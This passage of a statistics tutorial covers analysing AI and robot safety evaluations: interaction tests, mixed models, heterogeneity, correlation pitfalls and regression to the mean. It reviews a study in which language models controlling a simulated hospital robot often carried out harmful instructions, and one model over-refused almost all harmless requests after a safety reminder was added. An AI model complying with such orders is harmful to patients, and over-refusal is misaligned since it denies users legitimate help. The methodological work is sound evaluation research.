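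This third model uses 20 coefficients for 20 observed rates, so it reproduces the table exactly and cannot help predict new results, but it is useful as a comparison. A likelihood-ratio test measures how much more probable the data are under this model than under the second. Twice the difference in log-likelihood is 19.0. If the odds ratio were the same in every scenario, this figure would roughly follow a chi-squared distribution with 9 degrees of freedom, one for each extra coefficient, which gives a p-value of about 0.025. This is moderate evidence that the odds ratio varies, but the approximation is rough with counts this small, and almost half of the 19.0 comes from the laundry scenario.

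### Significant in one scenario, not in another

Many evaluators skip this test and compare p-values instead. In the invented data, Fisher's test gave a p-value of 0.014 for boiling water and 0.24 for scissors, but these results don't establish that the safeguard works with boiling water and not with scissors.

Gelman and Stern (2006), in *The difference between "significant" and "not significant" is not itself statistically significant*, explain that the problem with this goes beyond the arbitrariness of the 0.05 cut-off, because even a large change in significance often reflects a difference that chance could easily produce. A 2005 post on Gelman's blog, *The difference between “statistically significant” and “not statistically significant”*, gives an example with two experiments, each with a standard error of 10. One finds an effect of 25, which is clearly significant, and the other finds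 an effect of 10, which clearly isn't. The difference of 15 between them has a standard error of √(10² + 10²), or 14.1, so it is only 1.1 standard errors from zero.

The safeguard reduced violations by 40 points in the boiling-water scenario (standard error 13.0) and by 20 points in the scissors scenario (standard error 12.2). The 20-point difference has a standard error of 17.9 and a p-value of 0.26, so the data provide little evidence that the safeguard works differently for the two hazards.

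P-values much further apart can also come from equal effects. *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), another post on the same blog, compares a p-value of 0.2, which almost everyone would dismiss, with one of 0.005, which most people would call strong evidence. These p-values correspond to estimates 1.28 and 2.81 standard errors from zero. If they came from two identical experiments, the difference between the estimates would be only about 1.1 times its standard error.

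An interaction test directly estimates how much an effect differs between scenarios. With two scenarios and two conditions, the interaction is the reduction in one scenario minus the reduction in the other. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), which tests AI agents on office tasks, used this test to study whether what it calls distance harms safety more when the instructions leave a required check unstated. The estimated interaction was −2.0 percentage points, with an interval from −4.9 to +0.9. The researchers had aimed for a margin of error of 5 points and achieved 2.9, so although they found no clear interaction, they could rule out a large one. Most nonsignificant interaction tests are too imprecise to do this. When two scenarios have equal standard errors, the difference between their effects has twice the standard error of the average effect. Detecting an interaction as large as the average effect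 therefore takes about four times as many trials.

Interactions matter most when an effect changes direction. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 401 questions about bias and safety through its chat page and through the developer programming interface, with and without web search. They asked each question three times in each condition. Without search, the chat page was less accurate than the programming interface on both benchmarks. With search, it was more accurate on one of them. A single average difference between the chat page and the programming interface would hide this reversal.

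Whether an interaction exists can also depend on the scale. In log-odds, the difference in effect between the boiling water and scissors scenarios has a p-value of 0.50 instead of 0.26. The imaginary safeguard that cut violations by 60% in every scenario shows this more clearly, because its reduction in percentage points ranges from 36 in the knife scenario to 0 where the baseline was zero. The claim that the effect varies by scenario is therefore incomplete unless the evaluator specifies how the effect is measured. Percentage points are usually better for planning because they can be converted into a number of injuries.

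### When a scenario has no violations

The interaction model can't give a finite odds ratio for the laundry scenario. The baseline robot had no violations there, and the log-odds of zero are minus infinity, so the odds ratio is infinite. Statisticians call this separation, which means that one condition perfectly predicts one of the outcomes. Software typically prints a huge coefficient with an even larger standard error and a p-value close to 1, which a hurried reader could mistake for evidence that the safeguard did no harm. Separation is common in safety work because a good safeguard often reduces some violation counts to zero.

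An old remedy is to add half a violation and half a safe trial to each condition. For the laundry scenario, this gives an odds ratio of (3.5/17.5) / (0.5/20.5), or 8.2, with a 95% interval of about 0.4 to 170. The wide interval correctly reflects how little information the data contain. For a single two-by-two table like this one, the adjustment gives the same estimate as Firth's method, a penalised form of logistic regression that also works in larger models. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) uses a different penalty, ridge, when its software detects separation. Ridge penalises large coefficients, which pulls the estimates toward zero and keeps them finite. The size of the penalty affects the estimates, so the evaluator has to report it.

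Some researchers drop the groups that cause the problem. *Lumen-bench* excludes three language models that never produced a harmful outcome and fits its regression to the remaining 27. This loses no information about the odds ratio, because a model with no violations under any prompt can't show how much a prompt changes the odds. But the result describes only language models that sometimes fail. The average reduction in percentage points would be smaller across all 30 models than across the 27, because the other three had no violations to prevent.

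Working in percentage points avoids the need to drop any scenario, since a change from 0% to 15% is simply 15 points.

### Letting baselines and effects vary

The three models above treat the ten scenarios as the only ones of interest. A mixed model treats them as draws from a larger population:

logit(p) = (a + uₛ) + (b + vₛ) × safeguard.

Here a is the baseline log-odds in a typical scenario and b is the typical effect. The term uₛ is how far scenario s's baseline lies from the typical one, and vₛ is how far its effect does. The model assumes that these deviations follow bell curves centred on zero, and estimates the width of each curve and the correlation between them. Five numbers then describe both the tested scenarios and the ones nobody has tested. (Similar models exist for counts, such as crashes per mile.)

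Fitting the model to the invented data gives roughly a = −1.4 and b = −0.8, with a standard deviation of about 1.2 for both bell curves. The safeguard therefore lowers the violation rate from about 20% to 10% in a typical scenario. About two-thirds of scenarios would have baseline rates between 7% and 45%.

The estimated correlation is −1, which means the safeguard helps most where the baseline is worst. The table shows the same pattern, since the safeguarded rate was about 10% almost everywhere. Software would give a "singular fit" warning, a sign that an estimate has hit its limit. Here, the safeguarded counts (eight 2s, a 1 and a 3) vary less than chance alone would normally make them.

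A typical scenario improves by 10 points, but the average improvement is larger. The conversion from log-odds to rates is curved, so very dangerous scenarios raise the average rate more than very safe ones lower it. To get the average, the evaluator converts the log-odds to a rate for each possible scenario, then averages the rates. That gives a baseline of about 24% and a reduction of about 14 points, close to the observed 15. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* averages in the same order. A company that wants to know how many injuries a safeguard would prevent needs the average reduction.

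The standard error of b is about 0.5, so the interval for the typical odds ratio runs from about 0.2 to 1.2 and includes 1, which means no effect. The t-test on the ten differences narrowly excluded no effect. The two methods weigh the scenarios differently. The t-test uses percentage points, so the knife scenario dominates. The regression uses log-odds, so a rise from almost never to occasionally counts as heavily as a large fall from a high rate.

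Many published mixed models leave out vₛ, so the baseline can vary but the safeguard, or whatever is under test, has one effect for all scenarios. Encarnación and colleagues fitted a separate baseline for each question, and *Lost in Delusion* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond to users with delusions, fitted one for each simulated user and each conversation. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) fitted a baseline for each family of models.

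Varying baselines account for some scenarios being harder than others, but not for a safeguard that helps in only some scenarios. In the invented data, an ordinary linear model with varying baselines and one shared effect would give the average reduction a standard error of about 3.6 points, compared with 6.5 at the scenario level. A mixed model's interval therefore doesn't necessarily apply to new scenarios, and readers should check whether the model lets the effect vary by scenario.

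*When Does Cross-View Consistency Matter in Multi-View Appearance Augmentation?* (2026), a study of robot policies on seven tasks, distinguishes the average effect from the effect on each task. Its main model lets the baseline vary by task and by training run within a task, and the paper reports average effects in percentage points. It states that the interval for the average is not a guarantee for each task or a prediction for a new one, and it fits a separate model with an effect for each task. *Memory Without Curation* (2026) uses a simpler method, pooling successes and failures across tasks, and also states that its plots don't show variation across tasks.

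### One model for pairing and clustering

For simple designs, mixed models give the same answers as Miller's paired and clustered standard errors. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, writes each score as the sum of an overall mean, a system effect, a question effect, and noise. When two systems answer the same questions, the test statistic for a difference between them is the square of the paired t-statistic, so the p-value is the same.

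For clustered questions, he adds an effect for the cluster. The mixed model then gives the same clustered standard error as Miller's formula if every pair of questions within a cluster is equally correlated and that correlation is the same in every cluster. Miller's formula does not need this condition because it uses the observed products of scores. If the two methods disagree, the questions in some clusters are probably more closely related than those in others.

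The regression needs terms for both the subject and the question. Mandujano Reyes compared six language models on 1,497 questions from 14 subjects. His first regression had a term only for the subject, and the standard error of a difference between two systems was 1.57 percentage points, about what it would have been without any pairing. Adding a term for the question reduced it to 1.30, close to the 1.28 from the paired test. The subject term alone barely reduced the standard error because a hard subject lowers every system's score by the same amount, which cancels out in a comparison.

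The same cancellation limits how far the result applies to safeguards. In his model, a cluster is equally hard for all systems, so the difference between two systems is the same in every cluster. If the difference varies, as it does in the invented data, Miller's paired clustered formula accounts for the variation but this mixed model doesn't. Adding the vₛ term fixes this by letting the effect of the system vary by cluster.

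The mixed model has the advantage of extending easily to more than two systems and to clusters of unequal size, but it still requires correction for multiple comparisons. Of 15 pairs of language models, 5 differed significantly before correction and 3 afterwards. With the mixed model, only 2 did, because the third pair had a p-value of 0.0034 and the cut-off was 0.0033. Both methods are defensible, and their disagreement over this pair is due more to the cut-off than to the two models.

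### How much does the effect really vary?

The variation in the safeguard's true effect, or heterogeneity, can be estimated by hand. The ten differences have a standard deviation of 20.4 points, and so a variance of 417 squared points. Part of that is noise from having only 20 trials on each side. For a rate p measured in 20 trials, the estimated noise variance is p(1 − p)/19. Adding the noise of the two rates in each scenario and averaging over the ten scenarios gives 126. What remains is

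417 − 126 = 291,

and the square root is about 17. The true effects therefore appear to vary around their average of 15 points with a standard deviation of about 17 points. If the safeguard had reduced violations by the same number of points in every scenario, the ten differences would have had a variance of about 126, less than a third of what the table shows.

With a heterogeneity this large, the average says little about any one new scenario. A prediction interval gives a range for the effect there. It has to allow for the spread of true effects and for the uncertainty in the average itself:

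15 ± 2.26 × √(17² + 6.5²) ≈ 15 ± 41.

The multiplier 2.26 comes from the t-distribution for ten scenarios. The interval runs from −26 to +56 points, so in a new household situation the safeguard might prevent violations in more than half of trials, or might add them in about a quarter. The 95% interval for the average, from the same data, was 0.4 to 29.6 points.

Testing hundreds of scenarios would make the interval for the average very narrow, but the prediction interval would settle at about 15 ± 33 points because the effect itself varies that much between scenarios. A company could then be sure that its safeguard reduces violations on average without knowing whether it would reduce them in a particular customer's kitchen.

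The bell curve used in the calculation is crude because it allows a reduction of 56 points even in a scenario where the baseline rate is 5%. The logistic mixed model rules out such impossible reductions. It puts 95% of new scenarios between a rise of about 8 points and a fall of about 62, before allowing for uncertainty in its estimates. The two methods differ on how bad a new scenario could be, but they give closer estimates of how often the safeguard would increase violations, at about a fifth of new scenarios by the first calculation and a quarter by the second.

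Ten scenarios are also too few to measure heterogeneity well. If the effects are normally distributed, the 95% interval for the estimated standard deviation of 17 points runs from about 8 to 36 points. With five scenarios it would be much wider. Even if the true standard deviation were 8 points, ten scenarios with 20 trials per condition would show no more spread than expected by chance about a quarter of the time, and the estimated standard deviation would then be zero.

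Mandujano Reyes ran into this problem in a first version of his simulations. The software returned a singular fit and estimated zero variation between clusters, although he had built some into the data. This reduced the mixed model to an ordinary regression. An estimate of zero heterogeneity from a handful of scenarios is therefore weak evidence that a safeguard works equally well everywhere. In his main simulations, he calculated Miller's clustered standard error directly instead of fitting a mixed model.

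### NIST's mixed models for AI benchmarks

Many fields use mixed models routinely. *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation* (Medlin, Haman and colleagues, 2019) describes them as a standard technique for military field tests, where noise comes from several sources at once. AI evaluators have used them less, and NIST set out to encourage their use with its February 2026 report, AI 800-3.

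The report's distinction between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy matches the choice between fixed and sampled scenarios. Keller and colleagues compared ways of estimating the two accuracies, using simulated data and the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in many languages).

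The usual standard error made the intervals for benchmark accuracy much too wide, because it treats differences in difficulty between questions as noise. The usual intervals for generalized accuracy were valid, and running each question several times made them narrower. The mixed model gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy with even narrower intervals.

That extra precision depends on more assumptions. A mixed model needs the right link between difficulty and success, and it usually assumes that question difficulties follow a bell curve on the log-odds scale. If a few questions are impossible and the rest are easy, the curve fits badly. NIST says the models work well "when well specified" and offer some ways to check their assumptions. With only ten scenarios, the bell-curve assumption is hard to check, so an evaluator making a safety claim may prefer the simpler method despite its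 wider interval.

The mixed model also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. For example, a group of language models averaged about 83% on both of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks. When the task was reading small tables, the models tended to get a given question consistently right or consistently wrong. Their answers to the same question varied more from run to run when the task was judging logical arguments.

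For safety, how violations are spread across scenarios can matter more than the average rate. Suppose two robots both break a rule in 10% of trials. One does so in about 10% of trials in every scenario, and the other always does so in one scenario out of ten and never in the rest. The second robot's owner can forbid the one dangerous task until someone fixes the fault, but this wouldn't work for the first robot because it breaks the rule in every scenario.

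### Partial pooling and the role of the prior

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) offers a Bayesian version of the mixed model for AI evaluations. The researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), where a single attempt at a difficult task can cost hundreds of dollars, so evaluators often have fewer than 20 results per group. Their data are also nested, with repeated attempts grouped by question, questions by topic, and topics by broader domain.

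Their main tool is partial pooling, in which each group's estimate borrows from the others. In the invented data, an evaluator could trust each scenario's own difference, which is very noisy, or use the 15-point average for all of them, which ignores real variation. Partial pooling moves each estimate part of the way toward the average. If every scenario has the average amount of noise, the share of its distance from the average that each one keeps is

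291 / (291 + 126) ≈ 0.70.

The knife scenario's reduction shrinks from 50 points to about 39 (15 + 0.70 × 35), and the laundry scenario's rise shrinks from 15 points to about 6. This shrinkage corrects for luck, which usually contributes to the most extreme results in a table. But if the laundry scenario really is different from the others, pooling makes a true danger look smaller, so evaluators should show the raw counts as well.

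A Bayesian model also needs a prior, a statement of which values are plausible before looking at the data. For heterogeneity, the important prior is the one on how much groups differ. In their first two examples, Luettgau and colleagues use a half-normal distribution with a scale of 0.1 in log-odds, which puts about 95% of its probability on a between-group standard deviation below 0.2.

This did no harm in the first example. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model, answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions, and with that much data the regression still estimated very different success rates, 47% for coding and 84% for reasoning. It also put overall performance midway between the two. A plain average of all answers would be about 78%, because most of the questions tested reasoning.

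With little data, the same prior could determine the result. The invented scenarios differ in their effects by about 1.2 in log-odds, six times what is plausible under the prior. A single scenario's log odds ratio has a standard error of about 0.9. If the model put the standard deviation of the true effects at 0.2, each scenario's estimate would keep only about 5% of its distance from the average, and the safeguard would seem to work almost equally well everywhere. An evaluator with ten scenarios should use a wider prior, such as one with a scale of 1, and report whether the conclusion changes under other reasonable priors. Luettgau and colleagues recommend simulating data from the prior before the analysis to check whether it implies sensible results. This check would reveal a prior that is too narrow, as this one is.

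Their proposed rule for equivalence needs more caution. It treats two systems as performing equivalently if the 95% interval for one lies entirely inside the interval for the other. By that rule, the two versions of the robot would be equivalent in the dishwasher scenario, where their intervals are identical, but the equivalence test described earlier showed that 20 trials of each version are far too few to support that conclusion.

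Their third example deals with tasks that a system either always passes or always fails. The researchers gave four language models 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of AI agents, with about ten attempts per task. Success rates clustered at 0% and 100%. Under an ordinary logistic model, most rates would gather around a middle value, so they used a beta-binomial model, which gives each task its own success probability and allows those probabilities to cluster at both ends. It predicted the data better than the ordinary model. Robots in fixed scenarios may well behave the same way, for example if a camera never captures the child behind the worktop. An evaluator can check for this by plotting the violation rate for each scenario before choosing a model.

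## What correlations across scenarios and systems show

Evaluators often report a correlation alongside a reduction in violations, or instead of one. They may write that violation rates with and without a safeguard correlate strongly across scenarios, that the safeguard helped most in the scenarios with the highest baseline rates, or that newer systems tend to be safer. A correlation coefficient measures how closely two lists of numbers rise and fall together, but not whether one list is lower than the other.

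### Two coefficients and their intervals

Pearson's coefficient, r, compares each number with the average of its own list:

r = sum of (x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(sum of (x − x̄)² × sum of (y − ȳ)²).

Suppose x is a scenario's violation count without the safeguard and y is its count with it. Each product in the numerator is positive when both counts are above their averages or both are below, and negative when one is above and the other below. The denominator scales the result to between −1 and +1, where either extreme means the points lie exactly on a straight line.

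In the invented data, the average count is 5 without the safeguard and 2 with it. Eight of the ten safeguarded counts equal this average of 2, so those scenarios add nothing to the numerator of r. The plate scenario adds (−5) × (−1) = 5 and the laundry scenario adds (−5) × (+1) = −5. The numerator is therefore zero, which makes r zero.

Spearman's coefficient, ρ, applies the same formula to each number's rank in its list, with tied numbers sharing their average rank. It equals +1 when y always increases with x, even if the points lie on a curve, and using ranks limits the effect of any one extreme value. It is also zero for these two lists of counts.

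Ordinary intervals work badly for correlations because the coefficient can't go beyond 1. The usual solution is Fisher's transformation,

z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)),

which has a roughly bell-shaped distribution. For normally distributed data, its standard error is about 1/√(n − 3), as *Improved procedures and computer programs for equivalence assessment of correlation coefficients* explains. The evaluator adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors and converts the two ends back to correlations. For Spearman's coefficient, a common choice is the slightly larger standard error √((1 + ρ²/2) / (n − 3)), which *An introduction to new robust linear and monotonic correlation coefficients* also uses for several newer measures.

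Here n is the number of scenarios, regardless of how many trials each one had. With ten scenarios and an r of 0, the 95% interval runs from −0.63 to 0.63, so ten scenarios are enough to detect only very strong correlations.

### The same order, but not lower rates

A high correlation between baseline and safeguarded rates shows that the scenarios kept their order and relative spacing. It is compatible with any average change, including an increase:

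| Imaginary safeguard, applied to the ten baseline rates | Correlation between the two sets of rates | Average reduction, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves every rate as it was | 1 | 0 |
| Cuts every rate by 60% | 1 | 15 |
| Adds 10 points to every rate | 1 | −10 |
| The invented safeguard | 0 | 15 |

Clifton and Clifton (2019) point out in *The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score* that the correlation between two measures does not assess their agreement. Two judges' violation counts could correlate perfectly even if one judge flags twice as many violations as the other.

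Models can rank differently on two tests even when the rank correlation is high. *SSP-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language models, compares how often models refuse harmless questions on existing tests and on newly generated ones. Spearman's coefficient was 0.82, which the paper calls strong agreement, but 18% of the 190 pairs of models were not in the same order on both.

The correlation is still useful for other purposes. A high correlation means that the scenarios that were most dangerous before the safeguard are still the most dangerous, and that pairing by scenario makes the estimate of the average reduction more precise. If the correlation is near zero, baseline rates don't predict which scenarios are most dangerous now. A robot's owner who kept watching the knife scenario because it had the worst baseline would miss that laundry beside a baby now has the highest observed rate, although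 the difference between 3 violations and 2 is too small to rank the scenarios reliably.

### The baseline is part of the reduction

In the invented data, baseline counts have a correlation of zero with safeguarded counts but 0.99 with reductions. The second correlation is high because the reduction is the baseline minus the safeguarded count, so the baseline appears on both sides of the comparison, which statisticians call mathematical coupling. An evaluator could mistake this correlation for strong evidence that the safeguard works best in the scenarios with the most baseline violations.

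Coupling produces a correlation even when nothing has happened. Take two independent noisy measurements, B and S, with the same variance v, as if an evaluator had measured ten equally dangerous scenarios twice with a useless safeguard. The difference B − S has variance 2v. Its covariance with B is v, because S is unrelated to B. The correlation is therefore

v / √(v × 2v) = 1/√2 ≈ 0.71.

With ten scenarios, the standard test of whether a correlation of 0.71 differs from zero gives a p-value of about 0.02. But the test assumes the correlation would be zero if the safeguard did nothing, which is wrong here.

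Chiolero, Paradis and colleagues (2013), in *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable*, give the same figure with a minus sign because they subtract the baseline from the later value. They describe many trials of blood pressure drugs in which patients with the highest initial readings had the largest falls. This misled researchers into concluding that the drugs were more potent in those patients, but the pattern disappeared under more suitable analyses.

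The general formula, which Clifton and Clifton derive for the change score, shows why the invented data give 0.99 and not 0.71. Written for a reduction, it is

(s₀ − r × s₁) / √(s₀² + s₁² − 2 × r × s₀ × s₁),

where s₀ and s₁ are the standard deviations of the baseline and safeguarded rates and r is the correlation between them. The baseline rates have a standard deviation of 20.3 points and the safeguarded rates only 2.4. With r at zero, the result is 20.3 / √(20.3² + 2.4²), or 0.99. *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule*, a paper on how patients regain lost function, writes the formula in terms of the ratio of the two variances. As that ratio approaches zero, the correlation between baseline and reduction approaches 1, whatever the value of r.

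The correlation of 0.99 adds nothing to what the table already showed, which is that the safeguarded rate was close to 10% in every scenario. Whether the worst scenarios really improved most depends on whether their true baseline rates were higher. If all ten scenarios had a true baseline rate of 25%, counts as spread out as 0 to 12 would occur only about once in 100,000 experiments. This calculation, not the correlation coefficient, shows that the scenarios differ in danger and that the worst ones improved most.

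Chiolero and colleagues compare several ways to study how a reduction relates to the baseline when there is one measurement before and one after. Oldham's method correlates the reduction with the average of the two measurements. It correctly gives zero for two independent measurements of equal variance. For the invented data it gives 0.97, because the spread between scenarios shrank so much. But the method estimates the relationship with the average, not with the baseline, and it can also mislead when true effects vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the baseline.

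Blomqvist's method corrects the regression slope of change on baseline for measurement error. If k is the share of the baseline variance that is noise,

corrected slope = (observed slope + k) / (1 − k).

In the invented data, noise accounts for about 79 of the 411 squared points of variance in the baseline rates, so k is 0.19. The observed slope is −1, meaning that the change is one point lower for each extra point of baseline rate. The corrected slope is (−1 + 0.19) / 0.81, which is also −1.

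The correction makes a larger difference in other data. Chiolero and colleagues simulated the body mass index of 500 children, with a true correlation of +0.6 between the index at age five and its increase by age ten. When measurement error was as large as the real differences between children at the start, their settings imply a simple correlation of about −0.2, which has the wrong sign. Blomqvist's method recovered the right answer on average, but only with an accurate figure for the measurement error. In robot evaluations, repeated trials of each scenario provide that figure.

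### Regression to the mean

A high violation rate usually reflects both the scenario and chance, so it tends to fall on retesting even if nothing has changed. This is called regression to the mean. Suppose all ten scenarios had a true violation rate of 25% and the evaluator ran each 20 times. The scenario with the most violations would have about 8 on average, or 40%. If the evaluator then tested a safeguard that had no effect in that scenario alone, the expected rate would be 25%, and the safeguard would appear to have cut the rate by 15 percentage points. *Regression to the mean* (2005) notes that the effect is larger when there is more measurement error and when researchers follow up only a subsample selected by its baseline value.

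The statistician Martin Bland illustrates regression to the mean with a trial of borage oil for eczema. The 140 patients joined because their eczema was bad enough to make them seek help. Their average symptom score then fell whether or not they received the active treatment.

In the invented data, noise makes up 19% of the variance in baseline rates, so on a second baseline run each scenario's rate should be about 81% as far from the 25% average as it was on the first. The knife scenario's rate would fall from 60% to about 53% (25 + 0.81 × 35). The average over all ten scenarios shouldn't move, because lucky and unlucky results cancel. Regression to the mean is therefore a problem for claims about selected scenarios, but not for claims about the average, as long as the evaluator keeps every scenario.

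Suppose, though, that the evaluator tested the safeguard only in the three scenarios where the baseline rate was 40% or more. In those scenarios, the average rate is 50% at baseline and 10% with the safeguard, an apparent reduction of 40 points. The expected average in a second baseline run is about 45%, so a fairer estimate of the reduction is 35 points.

One remedy is to choose the scenarios using a first set of trials, then measure the reduction against only new baseline trials. This also removes the shared error from a correlation between baseline and reduction, although Chiolero and colleagues warn that noise in the new measurement will still pull that correlation toward zero.

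The other remedy is a control group selected in the same way but not given the safeguard. The drop in violations in this group shows how much of the improvement would have happened anyway. In medicine, the control group has to be other patients. A robot evaluator can run the old system again alongside the new one in the same selected scenarios. These new runs of the old system serve as the control, and they are also affected by any changes in the lab.

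Where the control group consists of different scenarios, Clifton and Clifton recommend analysis of covariance, a regression of the form

later score = a + b × baseline score + c × group,

where "group" is 1 for the treated group and 0 for the controls, and c is the treatment effect. Subtracting the baseline score from both sides turns b into b − 1 and leaves c and its interval unchanged. It therefore makes no difference whether the outcome is the later score or the change, provided the baseline is in the model. Using the change without that adjustment does not remove regression to the mean. Their method is for continuous scores, so it suits violation rates based on many trials better than single yes-or-no outcomes.

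### Seventy-two models and one hospital robot

Correlations across systems raise further problems, most of which appear in a study of hospital robots. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) gave 72 language models control of a simulated robot in a patient's room. Each model received a description of the room, a list of 11 robot skills and one harmful instruction, such as to ignore a sounding emergency alarm. The model could refuse or reply with a plan of action. The software only acknowledged each command, and no robot moved.

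The 270 harmful instructions were split evenly among nine categories, including delaying an emergency response and stealing medical supplies. A language model, GPT-5.4, judged whether each response broke at least one of the American Medical Association's principles of medical ethics. The average violation rate was 54.4%, and rates for individual models ranged from 6.3% to 98.1%.

Newer and larger models tended to break fewer rules. Only open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, have published sizes. The intervals below come from applying the formula for Spearman's coefficient to the study's figures.

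| Violation rate correlated with | Models | Spearman's ρ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release date, all models | 72 | −0.61 | −0.75 to −0.43 |
| Release date, proprietary models | 26 | −0.40 | −0.69 to 0.00 |
| Release date, open-weight models | 46 | −0.46 | −0.67 to −0.18 |
| Size, open-weight models | 46 | −0.36 | −0.59 to −0.07 |

Violation rates correlate more strongly with release date across all models than within the proprietary or open-weight group alone. The median violation rate was 23.7% for proprietary models and 72.8% for open-weight ones, so the overall correlation probably reflects the difference between the groups as well as progress over time. Within some families, such as Gemini and Qwen, newer versions were not consistently safer.

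Model size and release date are also correlated, so Nakao and Takemoto included both in a mixed-effects model of 45 open-weight models, with a separate baseline for each of four families. A model one standard deviation larger (on a logarithmic scale) had a violation rate 10.5 points lower (interval 5.5 to 15.4), and a model released one standard deviation later had a rate 13.0 points lower (interval 8.5 to 17.6). Both relationships remained clear when they repeated the analysis on all 12,150 individual responses from these models.

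The estimated variation between model families was zero after accounting for size and date. The researchers interpret this as meaning that family differences mostly reflect size and age, but they caution that the evidence from four families is only suggestive. They are right to be cautious, because Llama models still had high violation rates at 70 billion parameters, and a zero estimate is common with so few groups even when the groups differ.

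These are associations across models, each summarised by one average over 270 instructions. They don't isolate the effect of any change a developer made. Neither regression allowed the effect of date or size to differ by category, so newer models could be much safer about theft and no safer about emergencies, and the coefficients would look the same.

### A reminder tested on the worst models

The study directly tested one safeguard, Self-Reminder, which adds a sentence before the robot's instructions and another after the user's request, both telling the model to be a responsible AI and not to produce harmful content. The researchers applied it to the 17 models whose baseline violation rate was above 80%. The average rate fell from 90.1% to 84.6%, with decreases in 15 of the 17 models. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test on the 17 differences gave a p-value of 0.001.

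Because the models were chosen for their high baselines, their rates would be expected to fall somewhat through regression to the mean, but this effect should be small. If every response were an independent random draw, chance would move a typical model's rate by about 2.5 points over 270 instructions. The rates of the 72 models have a standard deviation of 27.8 points, so noise would account for less than 1% of their variance. The selected models averaged about 36 points above the overall mean, so regression to the mean would explain roughly 0.3 points of their observed 5.5-point fall. The effect may be even smaller, because the researchers used the least random setting wherever a model allowed it.

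Rewording is a more plausible problem. Adding any sentence might change some borderline responses, and models selected for bad results under one wording would tend to do a little better under another. To explain the whole fall, these random effects would need a standard deviation of about 11 points, which seems too large given that the 17 changes ranged from −13.0 to +3.3. A control condition with a neutral sentence of the same length would settle the question.

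The selection also limits the conclusion because it leaves out the 55 models with lower baselines, including nearly all the ones a hospital would consider. The researchers suggest that poorly aligned models have little capacity to benefit from a reminder. If so, safer models might benefit more, though they could also have less room to improve.

The p-value of 0.001 comes from a test across models, so it doesn't show that the reduction held across the nine categories. A fall of 5.5 points is about 15 of the 270 instructions per model. All 15 could be in one category, whose violation rate would fall by 50 points while the other eight rates stayed the same. If this happened in every model, the p-value would be just as small. The rate could also have risen in two categories and fallen in seven. The paper doesn't break down the reminder's effect by category or claim that the effect was uniform.

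A test of whether a reduction in violations holds across scenarios would start from the reduction in each category or, better, in each instruction, with the instructions grouped by category. Looking at categories separately matters in this study because the baseline models in most families did worst on delaying emergencies and tampering with devices, where a harmful order can resemble a routine one. A reminder that worked only against obvious theft would not reduce violations in those two categories.

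An overall result across models can also hide a severe failure in one of them. The researchers rewrote all 270 instructions as harmless requests and measured how often each model refused them (the over-refusal rate). The reminder had no significant effect on this rate overall (p = 0.57), with increases in nine models and decreases in seven. But in medgemma-4b-it, a small medical model, the rate rose from 7.0% to 96.3%. A signed-rank test uses only the direction and rank of each change, so this 89-point increase counted no more than a smaller one would have if it were still the largest. The model also still broke a rule on at least 71.9% of the harmful instructions, because no model ended below that rate. The researchers describe it as functionally inoperative.

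### Related models are not independent witnesses

The signed-rank test treats the 17 models as independent, but many of them share a parent model. The three largest reductions came from medical versions of general-purpose models. Two of these are different sizes of Med42, which is based on Llama 3.

Nakao and Takemoto also compared 14 medical models with the general-purpose models they came from. Medical training made no significant difference overall, with the violation rate falling in 7 of the 14 pairs. But the rate fell consistently in the UltraMedical models and rose in the Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe models. Because the result depended heavily on who did the training, the pairs are closer to a handful of independent observations than to 14.

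No Claude or Gemini model had a baseline near 80%, so there are at most six base families among the 17 models in the reminder test. If an evaluator counted each family once and violations fell in all six, a sign test would give a p-value of 2/2⁶, or 0.03. With five families, it would be 0.06. The reminder may well have helped, but the evidence that it would help models from a new family is much weaker than a p-value of 0.001 suggests.

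In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 open-weight models on four safety benchmarks, and they too found that models from the same family behaved similarly. Llama models from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1 almost never produced harmful output on one benchmark, but refused 7% to 9% of harmless prompts. Qwen models refused few harmless prompts in every generation. However, the differences between the two families were not statistically significant with so few generations per family.

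How closely models are related is difficult to quantify. *Hidden Clones* (2026) examined which questions 17 models for interpreting images got right. The average correlation between two models was 0.67 within a family and 0.53 across families, and the paper estimates that the 17 models carry the information of fewer than three independent voters. Much of that correlation presumably comes from questions that are hard for every model, so it doesn't follow that the reminder test had only three independent results.

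*How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) reports correlations of 0.44 to 0.65 between a base model and its instruction-trained version, about 0.78 within a series of versions, and 0.90 between successive snapshots of one training run. The same snapshots correlated at only 0.56 on a different score, and the paper warns against applying correlations from one measure to another. An evaluator can avoid choosing a discount for correlation by resampling or testing whole model families, but this makes the sample much smaller.

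### How pooling can hide or reverse a relationship

The researchers also gave the harmless instructions to all 72 models without the reminder. Over-refusal averaged 11.9%, and 44 models refused fewer than 10% of the requests. The correlation between violation rate and over-refusal rate was −0.10 across all 72 models (p = 0.41), but −0.89 within the seven Claude models and −0.82 within the seven Gemini models. In both families, the versions that broke fewer rules tended to refuse more harmless requests.

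Six imaginary models show how this can happen:

| Model | Violation rate | Over-refusal rate | Over-refusal if family B refuses 20 points more |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 5% | 30% | 30% |
| A2 | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| A3 | 15% | 10% | 10% |
| B1 | 75% | 30% | 50% |
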